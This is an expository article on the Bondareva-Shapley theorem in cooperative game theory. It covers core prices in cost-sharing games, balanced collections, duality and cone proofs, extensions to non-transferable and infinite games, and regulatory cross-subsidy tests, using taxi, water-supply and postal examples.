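# The Bondareva-Shapley Theorem and the Core of Cost-Sharing Games

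## Cost functions, prices and the core

The Bondareva-Shapley theorem is a result in cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups can achieve together and how their members might divide the gains or costs. In the cost-sharing version, a provider knows what it would cost to serve any group of users. The theorem gives an exact test of whether the provider can divide the cost of serving everyone so that no group would pay less by leaving and buying the service for itself. The Soviet mathematician Olga Bondareva published the theorem in 1963, and the American Lloyd Shapley, who had found it independently, published it in 1967.

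### Players, costs and prices

A player is a user whom the provider serves and charges, and N is the set of all n players. A coalition is any non-empty set of players, including a single player or all of N. The cost function c gives the cost c(S) of serving each coalition S on its own, with c(∅) = 0. The players and the cost function together make up a game in which the players make no moves and the only question is how to split the bill.

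For example, suppose riders going to the same place share taxis that each seat two and cost 1 however full they are. A coalition S of |S| riders needs |S|/2 taxis, rounded up, so c(S) = ⌈|S|/2⌉. The cost is 1 for one or two riders and 2 for three or four. *Cost Sharing* (Kesselheim, 2021) uses the same function with train tickets that cover up to two people.

A price list sets an amount yᵢ for each player i, and y(S) is the sum of the prices over the players in S. Prices satisfy budget balance if y(N) = c(N), meaning they bring in exactly what it costs to serve everyone. Prices can differ between players, and they can be zero or negative. A negative price is a payment to a player for joining.

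Suppose that some coalition S pays more than its stand-alone cost, so that y(S) > c(S). Its members can leave, buy the service for c(S), and share the difference equally, and then every one of them pays less than before. If y(S) ≤ c(S), no such plan exists, because any way of splitting c(S) leaves at least one member paying as much as before or more. The core is the set of price lists that satisfy

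- y(N) = c(N), and
- y(S) ≤ c(S) for every coalition S.

Prices in the core are stable because no coalition can save money by leaving. The argument that a coalition S would leave if charged more than c(S) in total assumes that its members can pass money among themselves, that getting organised costs them nothing, and that S can buy the service for c(S) whatever the other players do.

Stable charges can also be unfair. In another of Kesselheim's examples, five travellers can buy single tickets at 2 euros each or one group ticket for 5, so c(S) is the smaller of 2|S| and 5. Charging everyone 1 euro is stable, but so is charging 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, where two people travel free at the others' expense. Charging 3, 2, 0, 0 and 0 is not stable, because the first traveller could buy a single ticket for 2.

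### Four riders and three riders

Four taxi riders need two taxis, and a price of 1/2 per rider covers the total cost of 2. There are fifteen coalitions to check, but only their size matters. A single rider pays 1/2 and would pay 1 alone. A pair pays 1, which is the cost of its own taxi. Three riders pay 3/2 and would pay 2 on their own because they would need two taxis. No coalition gains by leaving, so the prices are stable.

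They are also the only stable prices. If we split the four riders into two pairs, neither pair can pay more than 1 and together they must pay 2, so each pair pays exactly 1. This holds for every possible pair, so all four prices must be equal.

With three riders the cost is still 2, and the pairs are now a problem. Stable prices would have to satisfy y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, y₁ + y₃ ≤ 1 and y₂ + y₃ ≤ 1. Each rider appears in two of these constraints, so adding them gives

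2(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) ≤ 3,

and the three riders together can pay at most 3/2. The taxis cost 2. The core is empty, and no amount of clever bargaining will change that.

If each rider pays 2/3, any two of them together pay 4/3 for a ride they could have for 1. If riders 1 and 2 leave and pay 1/2 each, rider 3 would have to pay the full fare of 1 alone. Rider 3 can therefore offer to share a taxi with rider 2, with rider 2 paying 0.4 and rider 3 paying 0.6. If rider 2 accepts, rider 1 is left alone and can make a similar offer to one of the others.

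### Kinds of cost function

A simple property of the cost function c might distinguish games with a nonempty core from those with an empty one. Four properties come up often.

A cost function is monotone if adding players never lowers the cost. Taxi costs are monotone. A museum might charge 2 per visitor but sell a ticket for 3 to parties of exactly three. Its cost function is not monotone, because two visitors cost 4 and three cost 3. Monotonicity rules out negative stable prices. Budget balance implies that player i pays c(N) minus what the others pay, and stability implies that the others pay at most the cost of serving them without i. So yᵢ is at least the extra cost of serving i, which is never negative when c is monotone. For three visitors to the museum, however, prices of 2, 2 and −1 are stable.

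A cost function is additive if each member has a fixed amount and the cost of any group is the sum of its members' amounts. If three bus passengers have fares of 1, 2 and 3, the first and third together cost 4. The core then contains only one price list, in which each passenger pays their own fare.

A cost function is submodular if the extra cost of adding a player never rises as the coalition grows. Kesselheim's group ticket example has this property, but the taxi example does not.

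| Players served | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis: total cost | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Taxis: extra cost of the last player | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group ticket: total cost | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Group ticket: extra cost of the last player | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A second rider travels free in a taxi that is already going, while a third needs a new one. The bottom row of the table is also the uneven but stable price list given earlier. The same method gives stable prices for every submodular cost function. The players are placed in any order, and each pays the extra cost of joining those ahead. A player's predecessors within a coalition S are also among its predecessors in N, so joining only those in S costs at least as much. These extra costs within S add up to c(S), so the members of S together pay at most c(S).

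The last of the four properties is subadditivity, which requires c(S ∪ T) ≤ c(S) + c(T) for all S and T. In other words, serving two groups together never costs more than serving them separately. Taxi costs are subadditive because two groups can always take the cars they would have hired separately. Subadditivity fails if two customers cost 1 each alone but 3 together. The core is then empty, because neither customer will pay more than 1 and their payments can't cover the total of 3.

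A cost function therefore has no stable prices if N costs more than two separate parts combined. The converse is false, because the three taxi riders have subadditive costs but an empty core. A small example in Feige's *On Maximizing Welfare when Utility Functions are Subadditive* (2007), originally about the value of items to a buyer, shows why. When the example is translated into monotone costs, every single player and every pair costs 1. If costs are submodular, all three players together must cost exactly 1. If costs are only subadditive, the three can cost as much as 2, as the taxi riders do. Fractional subadditivity, an intermediate condition, limits this cost to 3/2, which is also the most that three riders can pay under stable prices.

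### Profits instead of costs

Most of the literature is about dividing profits rather than costs. A function v gives the profit v(S) that each coalition S could make on its own, xᵢ is player i's payoff, and the core consists of the payoffs with x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every S. *On the closest balanced game* (Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues, 2026) defines the core this way. The inequality is the reverse of the one for cost games because players want to receive more and pay less.

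We can move between the cost and profit versions by counting savings. Let v(S) be what the members of S save by acting together, which is the sum of their separate costs minus c(S), and let xᵢ = c({i}) − yᵢ be player i's saving. Then x(S) ≥ v(S) is the same inequality as y(S) ≤ c(S). In the taxi game, a lone rider saves nothing, a pair saves 1, and three riders also save 1. The three would have to divide 1 among themselves, though any two could save that much without the third. This is the earlier impossibility in profit form. *A Survey of Consistency Properties in Cooperative Game Theory* (Driessen, 1991) therefore treats dividing savings and allocating costs as equivalent tasks.

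Terminology also varies. Cornet and Pintér (2026), in *On the Nonemptiness of the Core*, reserve "core" for the version with ≥ and call the version with ≤ the anti-core, while *Full characterization of core for nonlinear optimization games* (2026) uses "core" for both and reverses the inequalities for costs. Cornet and Pintér link the two versions through a dual game, which for costs is c*(S) = c(N) − c(N∖S), the extra cost of serving S once everyone else has been served. Under budget balance, "no coalition pays more than its stand-alone cost" and "no coalition pays less than the extra cost it causes" are the same requirement, because a coalition pays less than its extra cost exactly when the remaining players pay more than their stand-alone cost. This gives a second proof that the core is empty for three riders. Each rider adds 2 − 1 = 1 to the cost of serving the other two and so must pay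 at least 1, which brings the total to at least 3, but the taxis cost only 2.

### Where the theorem came from

Accounts of the core's origin differ. Driessen credits Donald Gillies with introducing and naming it, and sees the idea foreshadowed in how the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal agency that built dams, allocated its costs. Blume, in *A short and nice survey of Loyd Shapley contributions*, finds the modern core in both Gillies's 1953 doctoral thesis and Shapley's 1952 notes. Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, argues that Shapley first defined it as a solution, in 1955. The history of the theorem is clearer. Bondareva published it in Russian in 1963, while still a doctoral student. According to Driessen, van der Laan and colleagues, in *Russian Contributions to Game Theory and Equilibrium Theory*, researchers abroad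 learned that she had been first from a volume of English translations published at Princeton in 1968. By then Shapley (1967) had published the result in English, in *On balanced sets and cores*. The American Economic Association's *Lloyd Shapley, Distinguished Fellow 2007* traces the notion of "balanced" to that paper. Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, stated the theorem as: "A game has a core if and only if it is balanced." Balance is a condition on weighted collections of coalitions. Feige later restated the theorem for cost functions with non-negative cost shares, with fractional subadditivity with respect to N replacing balance.

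### Linear programs and their duals

Every condition in the definition of the core is linear in the prices, which is why linear programming applies. A linear program is the problem of making a linear expression as large or as small as possible subject to linear constraints. Here is one with two variables: maximise y₁ + y₂, subject to

- 2y₁ + y₂ ≤ 4,
- y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 5,
- y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0.

The choice y₁ = 1, y₂ = 2 satisfies all the constraints and gives y₁ + y₂ = 3. This is the maximum, because adding the first two constraints and dividing by 3 gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 3.

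The dual is the problem of finding the best multipliers for an argument of this kind. Multiply the first constraint by a ≥ 0 and the second by b ≥ 0, and add them:

(2a + b)y₁ + (a + 2b)y₂ ≤ 4a + 5b.

If 2a + b ≥ 1 and a + 2b ≥ 1, the left side is at least y₁ + y₂, so 4a + 5b is an upper bound on the original objective. The dual program minimises 4a + 5b under those two conditions. Taking a = 1 and b = 0 gives a bound of 4, while a = b = 1/3 gives a tighter bound of 3.

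Weak duality is the fact that the value of any choice that satisfies the dual constraints is at least the value of any choice that satisfies the original ones. Strong duality, which is harder to prove, is the fact that if either program has an optimal solution, so does the other, and the two optimal values are equal, as they are at 3 here.

If y₁ and y₂ may be negative, the combined constraint gives a bound on y₁ + y₂ only when the coefficients match exactly, so the dual conditions become 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 1. The multipliers a = 1, b = 0 no longer qualify. The theorem's conditions change in the same way, from "at least 1" in Feige's version, which requires non-negative prices, to "exactly 1" in the original, which allows prices of either sign.

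Adding up the pair constraints for three riders was an instance of weak duality. A multiplier of 1/2 on each pair showed that the riders could pay at most 3/2 in total. Conversely, by strong duality, whenever a game has no stable prices, some choice of multipliers on the coalitions proves it.

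## Deriving the theorem from linear-programming duality

Suppose a provider wants to collect as much money as possible from all the players without charging any coalition more than its stand-alone cost. This is a linear program with one variable for each player and one constraint for each coalition:

- maximise y(N),
- subject to y(S) ≤ c(S) for every coalition S.

Prices may have either sign. N is a coalition, so y(N) ≤ c(N) is one of the constraints and the maximum can't exceed c(N). If the maximum equals c(N), the prices that reach it are in the core; otherwise, the core is empty. The lecture notes *Characterization of games with non-empty core and games with coalition structures* use the corresponding program for profits, which minimises x(N) subject to x(S) ≥ v(S).

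### From prices to weights

To form the dual, choose a weight λ(S) ≥ 0 for each coalition, multiply the constraint for S by λ(S), and add up the results:

Σ λ(S) y(S) ≤ Σ λ(S) c(S).

The price y₁ appears on the left once for every coalition that contains player 1. With three players, and with 12 as shorthand for the coalition {1, 2}, its total coefficient is λ(1) + λ(12) + λ(13) + λ(123). Because prices may be negative, the inequality is a bound on y(N) only if every player's coefficient is exactly 1. The dual program is therefore

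- minimise Σ λ(S) c(S),
- subject to the weights of the coalitions containing player i adding up to exactly 1, for every player i,
- and λ(S) ≥ 0 for every coalition S.

Coalitions with positive weights that meet these conditions form a balanced collection. The three pairs of taxi riders, with a weight of 1/2 each, are one example. Any division of N into separate groups is another, with a weight of 1 on each group, and so is N alone. We can now state the Bondareva-Shapley theorem for costs:

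> The core is non-empty if and only if c(N) ≤ Σ λ(S) c(S) for every balanced collection.

### The proof

Suppose first that y is in the core, and take any balanced collection. Then

c(N) = y(N) = Σ λ(S) y(S) ≤ Σ λ(S) c(S).

The second equality holds because the weights multiplying each price sum to 1, and the inequality holds because no coalition pays more than its cost. This direction needs only weak duality.

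For the converse, suppose the inequality holds for every balanced collection. The first program is feasible because there are finitely many coalitions, so charging every player the same sufficiently negative price satisfies every constraint. The objective y(N) can't exceed c(N), so the program has an optimal solution, and by strong duality the largest possible y(N) equals the smallest possible weighted cost. That smallest cost is at least c(N) by assumption. So some price list satisfies every constraint and has y(N) = c(N), which puts it in the core.

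An example from Bludov and Musin (2025), in *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games*, shows the two programs meeting. They state it as a game of losses, which we can read as costs:

| Coalition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 23 | 123 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 | 15 | 20 | 22 | 28 | 32 | 35 |

Prices of 8, 12 and 15 are stable, but if the cost of serving all three players rises to 100, the core is empty. The highest cost at which the core is non-empty can be found by putting a weight of 1/2 on each pair, which gives a weighted cost of (22 + 28 + 32)/2 = 41. Prices that charge no group more than its own cost therefore cannot total more than 41. Prices of 9, 13 and 19 reach that total, charging each pair exactly its own cost and each single player less than their own cost. So the core is non-empty exactly when serving all three costs 41 or less.

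In that example, the weights fall only on coalitions that pay their full cost, a property called complementary slackness. Bludov (2026), in *Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems*, treats finding such a matching pair of prices and weights as the one hard step in proving strong duality. Complementary slackness also restricts core prices. If the weighted costs of a balanced collection sum to exactly c(N), the chain of relations above holds with equality throughout, so every stable price list charges each coalition in the collection its full stand-alone cost. This is why each pair among the four taxi riders had to pay exactly 1.

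Bludov also shows that we never need more positive weights than there are players. Twenty players form 1,048,575 coalitions, but if their core is empty, we can show this using at most twenty of them. *On the Set of Balanced Games* (2025) notes that there are only finitely many minimal balanced collections, so the test reduces to a finite list of inequalities.

The proof also works when some coalitions cannot form, for example because distance or law keeps their players apart. We drop the constraints for those coalitions and the corresponding weights, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. Bartl and Pintér (2022), in *On Balanced Games with Infinitely Many Players*, credit this extension to Faigle (1989).

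### Weights as shares of time

Bludov and Musin discuss Danilov's interpretation of the weights. Each player has one unit of time to divide among coalitions. A coalition S operates for λ(S) of the time, and each member contributes that much. The weights are balanced when every player's time is fully used. If a coalition's cost is proportional to the time it operates, the theorem means that stable prices exist exactly when no way of dividing the players' time among coalitions costs less than keeping everyone together all the time.

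The weights describe how each player divides their time, but they may not form a feasible schedule. Each of the three taxi riders spends half their time with each of the other two. Any two pairs share a rider, so only one pair can ride at once, and the three pairs would need one and a half units of time when only one is available. Doubling the weights turns these half-units into whole trips. Three taxi journeys, one for each pair, then give every rider two trips at a total cost of 3, while carrying all three riders together twice costs 4.

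Subadditivity does not guarantee a nonempty core because some balanced collections have no timetable, even though their weights exactly fill each player's time budget. If a balanced collection does have a timetable, the coalitions operating at any moment partition N, so by subadditivity their costs sum to at least c(N). The collection's weighted cost is the average of these sums over time, so it is also at least c(N). When costs are subadditive, therefore, only a balanced collection with no timetable can show that the core is empty.

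We can also use time shares to prove that every game in a class has a core, without calculating any prices. The lecture notes do this for market games, in which traders start with stocks of goods and a coalition's value v(S) is the most its members can get by redistributing their own goods. Each trader's valuation is concave, so an average of several bundles is worth at least the average of their values. For any balanced collection, the full group N can give each trader the weighted average of the bundles they would receive in their coalitions. Each trader's weights add up to 1, so this uses exactly the goods the traders own. By concavity, the total value of these averaged bundles is at least Σ λ(S) v(S). Hence v(N) ≥ Σ λ(S) v(S), which is the condition for a core in profit form.

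### Requiring non-negative prices

If a provider is unable or unwilling to pay people to join, we add the constraint yᵢ ≥ 0 for every player. The only change in the dual is that the weights of the coalitions containing each player must add up to at least 1, rather than exactly 1, because coefficients above 1 no longer invalidate the bound. Such weights form a fractional cover of N.

If costs are non-negative, the same proof works for non-negative prices, starting from prices of zero instead of very negative ones. Non-negative stable prices exist if and only if c(N) ≤ Σ λ(S) c(S) for every fractional cover of N. This is Feige's version of the theorem. Every balanced collection is a fractional cover, but many fractional covers are not balanced, so this condition is stricter than the one for balanced collections.

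The two tests can disagree, as they do for these costs:

| Coalition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 23 | 13 | 123 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Charge at prices 2, −1, 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

No coalition pays more than its cost and the total is 3, so the core is non-empty. But the coalitions 12 and 23, with a weight of 1 each, cover all three players for only 2. In terms of prices, adding y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 and y₂ + y₃ ≤ 1 gives

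y(N) + y₂ ≤ 2.

If y₂ is zero or positive, the players pay at most 2, which doesn't cover the cost of 3. For them to pay 3, y₂ must be at most −1, so player 2 receives at least 1 in every stable arrangement. Players 1 and 3 together will pay no more than 5, which leaves at most 2 for player 2 after covering the cost of 3. Prices of 3, −2 and 2 reach that limit.

The cover is not balanced because it serves player 2 twice. If the provider can serve someone twice and discard the duplicate, it can serve everybody for 2 instead of 3. Reducing every coalition's cost in the same way, so that serving player 1 alone also costs 1, makes prices of 1, 0 and 1 stable. If duplicate service is impossible or harmful, serving everybody still costs 3 and player 2 has to be paid.

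The disagreement disappears when costs are monotone. Every core price yᵢ is at least c(N) − c(N∖{i}), the extra cost of serving player i. Monotonicity makes this bound non-negative, so no core price is negative, and non-negative stable prices exist whenever any stable prices do. The argument needs only c(N) ≥ c(N∖{i}) for every player i, which is weaker than full monotonicity. In the example, adding player 2 to players 1 and 3 lowers the cost from 5 to 3, so the lower bound on y₂ is −2.

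We can see the same thing from the weights. If a cover gives player i a total weight of more than 1, we can move some weight from a coalition S that contains i to S∖{i}. The other players' total weights stay the same, and with monotone costs the weighted cost doesn't go up. Repeating this turns any cover into a balanced collection that costs no more, so a monotone cost function that passes the balanced test also passes the cover test.

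In a profit game, a player's core payoff xᵢ is at least v({i}), so core payoffs are non-negative as long as nobody makes a loss alone. Core prices in a cost game, however, can be negative even when every cost is positive.

### Bondareva's proof and Shapley's

Bludov and Musin report that Bondareva derived the theorem from linear-programming duality, while Shapley gave a short proof using convex cones. A convex cone is a set that contains all sums and non-negative multiples of its points. Textbooks give the duality proof, but a proof with cones lets us see where the prices come from.

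Each coalition S can be represented by an arrow from the origin in n + 1 dimensions. The first n coordinates are 1 for players in S and 0 for the others, and the last coordinate, the height, is c(S). The non-negative combinations of these arrows, together with all points directly above them, form a convex cone. The arrow for N ends at P = (1, …, 1, c(N)). If the cone contained a point directly below P, some balanced collection would cost less than c(N). So when the cost function passes the balancedness test, P lies on the underside of the cone.

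A flat surface then touches the cone at P, and the whole cone lies on or above it. The surface passes through the origin because the cone contains every positive multiple of P. It isn't vertical because the cone extends in every horizontal direction around P. Its height above (a₁, …, aₙ) is therefore y₁a₁ + … + yₙaₙ for some slopes yᵢ, which are the stable prices. At P the height is c(N), so y(N) = c(N). The arrow for any other coalition S ends on or above the surface, so y(S) ≤ c(S).

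A standard proof of strong duality uses the same kind of separation. The cone route proves only the part of strong duality that the theorem needs, instead of assuming the whole result as the duality route does. In practice, the duality route differs by also producing a linear program, which a computer can solve.

### When money does not transfer

The theorem assumes that money moves freely between players, so that one number, c(S) or v(S), describes everything a coalition can do. This assumption fails in an example by Bludov and Musin, where two people work together but only one of them can receive the payment, and passing on a share incurs a bank fee. In such games, each coalition has a set of achievable payoff lists, and it blocks a proposal if it can give each of its members strictly more. The core consists of the payoff lists that N can achieve and that no coalition blocks.

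The economist Herbert Scarf extended the idea of balance to these games. His condition requires N to be able to achieve any payoff list that every coalition in a balanced collection could provide to its own members. Scarf proved that games meeting this condition have a non-empty core. The condition is only sufficient in general, but when money can be transferred it reduces to the ordinary balance condition and is also necessary.

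In a small example, players 1 and 2 can together achieve payoffs of (1, 1) or (2, 0), or anything lower. All three players together can achieve only (1, 1, 0) or lower, and single players and the other two pairs can get nothing above zero. The list (1, 1, 0) is in the core, since players 1 and 2 can't both get more than 1. But Scarf's condition fails, because the coalitions 12 and 3 form a balanced collection and can each achieve their part of (2, 0, 0), while N can't achieve that list. With transferable money this wouldn't matter, because (2, 0) and (1, 1) would be two ways of dividing the same 2.

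Bludov and Musin describe later refinements that narrow the gap. Billera introduced a modified form of balance, and Predtetchinski and Herings found a necessary and sufficient condition for games in which the payoffs that N can achieve, and that are at least as good for each player as acting alone, form a non-empty, closed and bounded set.

Scarf proved his theorem with an algorithm that moves step by step towards a solution. *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* (Shapley, 1972) gives another path-following proof. Bludov obtains both linear duality and Scarf's theorem, for a normalised class of games, from one topological argument. At each point of a suitable space, some constraint is tightest, so the regions where each constraint is tightest cover the space. A covering theorem guarantees a point where the regions for a balanced collection all meet. That point and the balancing weights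 satisfy complementary slackness. The argument doesn't need the constraints to be linear, so it also works when transfers are costly.

### Infinitely many players

With infinitely many players, the linear program is no longer finite, and a list of individual prices may not determine what a coalition pays. Researchers therefore replace the price list with a charge function y that assigns an amount y(S) to each permitted coalition S. The charge function must be additive, so that two disjoint coalitions together pay the sum of their charges. It must also be bounded, so that the amounts coalitions pay or receive all stay within a fixed limit. Balanced collections still contain only finitely many coalitions.

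Schmeidler (1967) proved in *On Balanced Games with Infinitely Many Players* that the theorem still holds for bounded, non-negative profit functions. He started with a function defined only on part of the space and extended it one coalition at a time, showing at each step that a suitable value for the next coalition exists. Bartl and Pintér later proved the theorem for every profit function bounded below. For costs, the matching requirement is that c is bounded above, meaning that some number M is at least c(S) for every coalition S.

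With this bound, no coalition pays more than M under stable charges. Each coalition S also pays at least c(N) − M, because it pays c(N) minus what everyone else pays. Bartl and Pintér use a limit of this kind to extend the theorem from finite games to infinite ones. For any finite collection of coalitions, they divide the players into finitely many blocks so that each of those coalitions is a union of blocks. Treating each block as one player gives a finite game, which by the ordinary theorem has charges that satisfy the constraints for those coalitions. Because all such charges lie within a common limit, a compactness argument shows that some charge function satisfies all the constraints at once.

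Without the bound, the theorem can fail. Cornet and Pintér give a counterexample with one player for each natural number. The permitted coalitions are the finite ones and those that leave out only finitely many players. A finite coalition costs 1 per member, and a coalition that leaves out k players costs −k, so serving everyone costs 0. This cost function is additive, so it satisfies every balancedness condition with equality.

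Under any stable charge, five players together pay at most 5 and everyone else together pays at most −5. The total must be 0, so the five players also pay at least 5. The same reasoning fixes the charge for every finite group at 1 per member. The only candidate is therefore the cost function itself. Its values grow without limit, and the core allows only bounded charges, so the core is empty. The cost function would belong to the core if unbounded charges were allowed.

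An upper bound alone doesn't guarantee that a balanced profit game has a suitable bounded division of the profit. Bartl and Pintér give an example that is bounded above but not below, in which player n must receive at least 1/n for every n from 2 upwards. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so again no bounded division can meet the requirements.

Even a bounded charge function may not reduce to a list of individual prices. Bartl and Pintér (2023), in *The κ-core and the κ-balancedness of TU games*, consider a game in which every finite group has value 0 and every group that leaves out finitely many players has value 1. If we read these values as costs, the only stable arrangement collects 1 from all the players together but nothing from any individual. If the charges for countably many separate groups must also add up correctly, the theorem needs a stronger version of balance,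 which their paper supplies.

### The theorem as a result about asset prices

In November 2026, Cornet and Pintér derived the infinite version of the theorem from a result in mathematical finance. In their setting, traders buy assets today whose payoffs tomorrow depend on which of several states of the world occurs. An arbitrage is a set of trades that brings in money today and requires no payment tomorrow.

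| Cost sharing | Asset pricing |
|---|---|
| Player i | A possible state of the world tomorrow |
| Coalition S | An asset that pays 1 if the state is in S |
| Cost c(S) | The price of that asset today |
| All players N | A bond that pays 1 in every state |
| Balanced collection | A portfolio with the same payout as the bond |
| Stable price yᵢ | The value today of 1 paid in state i |

The three taxi riders correspond to three states. An asset that pays 1 in two of the three states costs 1, and the bond, which pays 1 in every state, costs 2. A trader can buy half a unit of each of the three two-state assets for 3/2, and this portfolio also pays exactly 1 in every state. The trader can therefore sell a bond for 2, use the portfolio to meet the payment, and keep 1/2, which is an arbitrage that corresponds to the empty core.

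In the finance theorem, prices need not be linear, so an asset that pays in two states may cost less than two assets that each pay in one of those states. The theorem states that if such prices permit no arbitrage and meet a boundedness condition, there is a linear valuation that never exceeds them. To apply it, Cornet and Pintér need a price for every payout, not just those of 0 or 1. They slice each payout into layers and price each layer with c. A payout of 3 in state 1, 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 3 costs c(12) + 2c(1), because one unit is paid in both states 1 and 2 and two more only in state 1. They then show that balance rules out arbitrage under this pricing, and that the linear valuation is a stable charge function.

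The same rule gives the selling price of the asset for S as c(N) − c(N∖S), the extra cost of serving S after everyone else. So each asset has a buying price c(S) and a possibly lower selling price, and stable charges lie between the two. Cornet's earlier solo derivation required the permitted coalitions to be closed under countable unions and placed a stricter limit on how much the game could vary. The new derivation needs only a bound on one side, and the example with a cost of 1 per player shows that this bound can't simply be dropped.

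## Checking a price list and testing a small cost function by hand

Suppose three towns need a water supply. Each could build its own plant or share one with either or both of the others, at these costs in millions:

| Coalition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 23 | 123 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 14 |

If an engineer proposes a way to split the 14, the towns need to check whether that price list is stable. Without a proposal, they need to find out whether any stable list exists. This is a separate task, because one list can fail while another passes.

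An equal split charges each town 4.67. Towns 1 and 2 pay 9.33 together, but they could share a plant for 9, so the split fails. A split in proportion to the towns' separate costs charges 4, 4.67 and 5.33. The pairs pay 8.67, 9.33 and 10, each less than a plant shared by that pair would cost, so this split is stable. If towns 1 and 2 could share a plant for 8.5, the proportional split would fail too, but prices of 3.5, 5 and 5.5 would still work. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982) compared proportional rules with methods from game theory in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, using a regional water supply in Sweden.

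A price list that passes every comparison proves that the core is non-empty, and a balanced collection that costs less than c(N) proves that it is empty. By duality, one of these proofs always exists. The proof of emptiness is usually much shorter because it never needs more coalitions than there are players, while a price list must be checked against every coalition.

### The stand-alone test and the incremental test

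The stand-alone test asks whether a coalition pays at most its own cost, y(S) ≤ c(S). The incremental test asks whether the players outside S pay at least what they add to the cost of serving S:

y(N∖S) ≥ c(N) − c(S).

As we saw with the dual game, the two tests are equivalent under budget balance because y(N∖S) = c(N) − y(S). In the equal split, towns 1 and 2 together pay 9.33, which exceeds their joint cost of 9 by 1/3. Town 3 adds 14 − 9 = 5 to the total cost but pays 4.67, so it underpays by the same amount.

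We need only one of the tests, but we have to apply it to every coalition. Applying both tests to single players isn't enough. Suppose four taxi riders pay 1, 1, 0 and 0. No rider pays more than the solo fare of 1 or less than their incremental cost, which is 0 because the other three need two taxis anyway. But the first two riders together pay 2, when they could share a taxi for 1.

Without budget balance, the stand-alone and incremental tests are no longer equivalent. A firm can pass every incremental test by charging everyone ten times its costs, or pass every stand-alone test by giving its service away. Regulation Body of Knowledge, a reference site for regulators, includes the budget-balance condition in its entry *Subsidy-Free Pricing*, which states that overcharging some customers implies undercharging others if the supplier earns only normal profits.

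### Firms with several products

A postal monopoly that also delivers parcels might overcharge people who send letters and use the money to undercut rival couriers. In 1975 the economist Gerald Faulhaber precisely defined this kind of cross-subsidy in *Cross-Subsidization: Pricing in Public Enterprises*. The players in Faulhaber's game are the customers in each market, as Baseman (1981) explains in *Open Entry and Cross-Subsidization in Regulated Markets*, and prices are subsidy-free if they lie in the core.

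Regulators have adopted both tests. In *Tests for assessing cross subsidy in Australia*, the ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, explains that the stand-alone test identifies the source of a subsidy and the incremental test identifies the recipient. A 2006 US law requires the postal regulator to stop monopoly products from subsidising competitive ones and ensure that competitive products cover their "attributable" costs, as Sidak describes in *Maximizing the U.S. Postal Service's Profits from Competitive Products*. Faulhaber (2005) revisited the tests in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services* because people had often misunderstood and misapplied them.

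Baseman's main example shows one way to misapply them. A separate firm could provide either of two services for 40. A monopolist provides both for 90, of which 50 is common cost and 20 is attributable to each service. The law protects its monopoly in service 2, but anyone may compete in service 1. If it charges 39 for service 1 and 51 for service 2, it breaks even and no rival can undercut it in service 1. The telephone company AT&T had argued before the US communications regulator that such prices involve no cross-subsidy as long as the competitive service covers its incremental cost. Service 1 does, since dropping it would save the monopolist only 20. Yet the customers of service 2 pay 51 for a service that a separate firm could provide for 40, and providing the two services costs 90 instead of 80.

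The two tests seem to disagree here because they use different costs. The 20 is 90 − 70, where 70 is what the monopolist itself would spend on service 2 alone. If we use the separate firm's 40 instead, service 1 adds 90 − 40 = 50, and its price of 39 fails the test. The tests are equivalent only when both use the same c(S).

A firm can also change how it produces to pass the incremental test. In a variant of the example, the cheapest joint plan costs 92, with 8 in common costs and 42 attributable to each service. Service 1 then fails the test at any price below 40. But the monopolist may be able to spend more on shared inputs and less on separate ones, such as 20 in common costs and 38 on each service. This raises total costs to 96, but service 1 passes.

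Faulhaber treats all the customers of a service as one player. *Supportable cost functions for the multiproduct firm* (Sharkey and Telser, 1978) applies the stand-alone test to any part of a firm's output. A cost function is supportable at a given output if there are unit prices for the products at which the whole output sells for exactly its cost and no smaller bundle sells for more than it would cost to produce alone. With a single product, this means that the average cost is no higher at full output than at any smaller output. Two taxi seats cost 1/2 each and three cost 2/3 each, so taxi costs are not supportable at three seats.

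Both approaches hold fixed the quantities that customers buy. But a rival who enters with a lower price may also sell more, so economists also ask whether prices are sustainable, meaning that no entrant can expect a profit. *Supportability, Sustainability, and Subsidy-Free Prices* (Mirman, Tauman and Zang, 1985) gives conditions under which subsidy-free prices are sustainable.

### Which balanced collections to test

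To find out whether any stable price list exists, we compare c(N) with the weighted costs of balanced collections. Even three players have infinitely many possible sets of weights, but we need to check only a few of them. A balanced collection is minimal if we can't remove any of its coalitions and rebalance the rest. Apart from N alone, which gives the empty condition c(N) ≤ c(N), three players have five minimal collections:

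| Collection | Weights | Weighted cost for the towns |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 each | 6 + 7 + 8 = 21 |
| 1, 23 | 1 each | 6 + 11 = 17 |
| 2, 13 | 1 each | 7 + 10 = 17 |
| 3, 12 | 1 each | 8 + 9 = 17 |
| 12, 13, 23 | 1/2 each | (9 + 10 + 11)/2 = 15 |

All five cost at least 14, so the core is non-empty.

A minimal collection has only one possible set of weights. If it had two, we could move in a straight line from one set past the other until some weight reached zero. Every player's total would stay at 1, so the coalitions that still had positive weight would form a smaller balanced collection.

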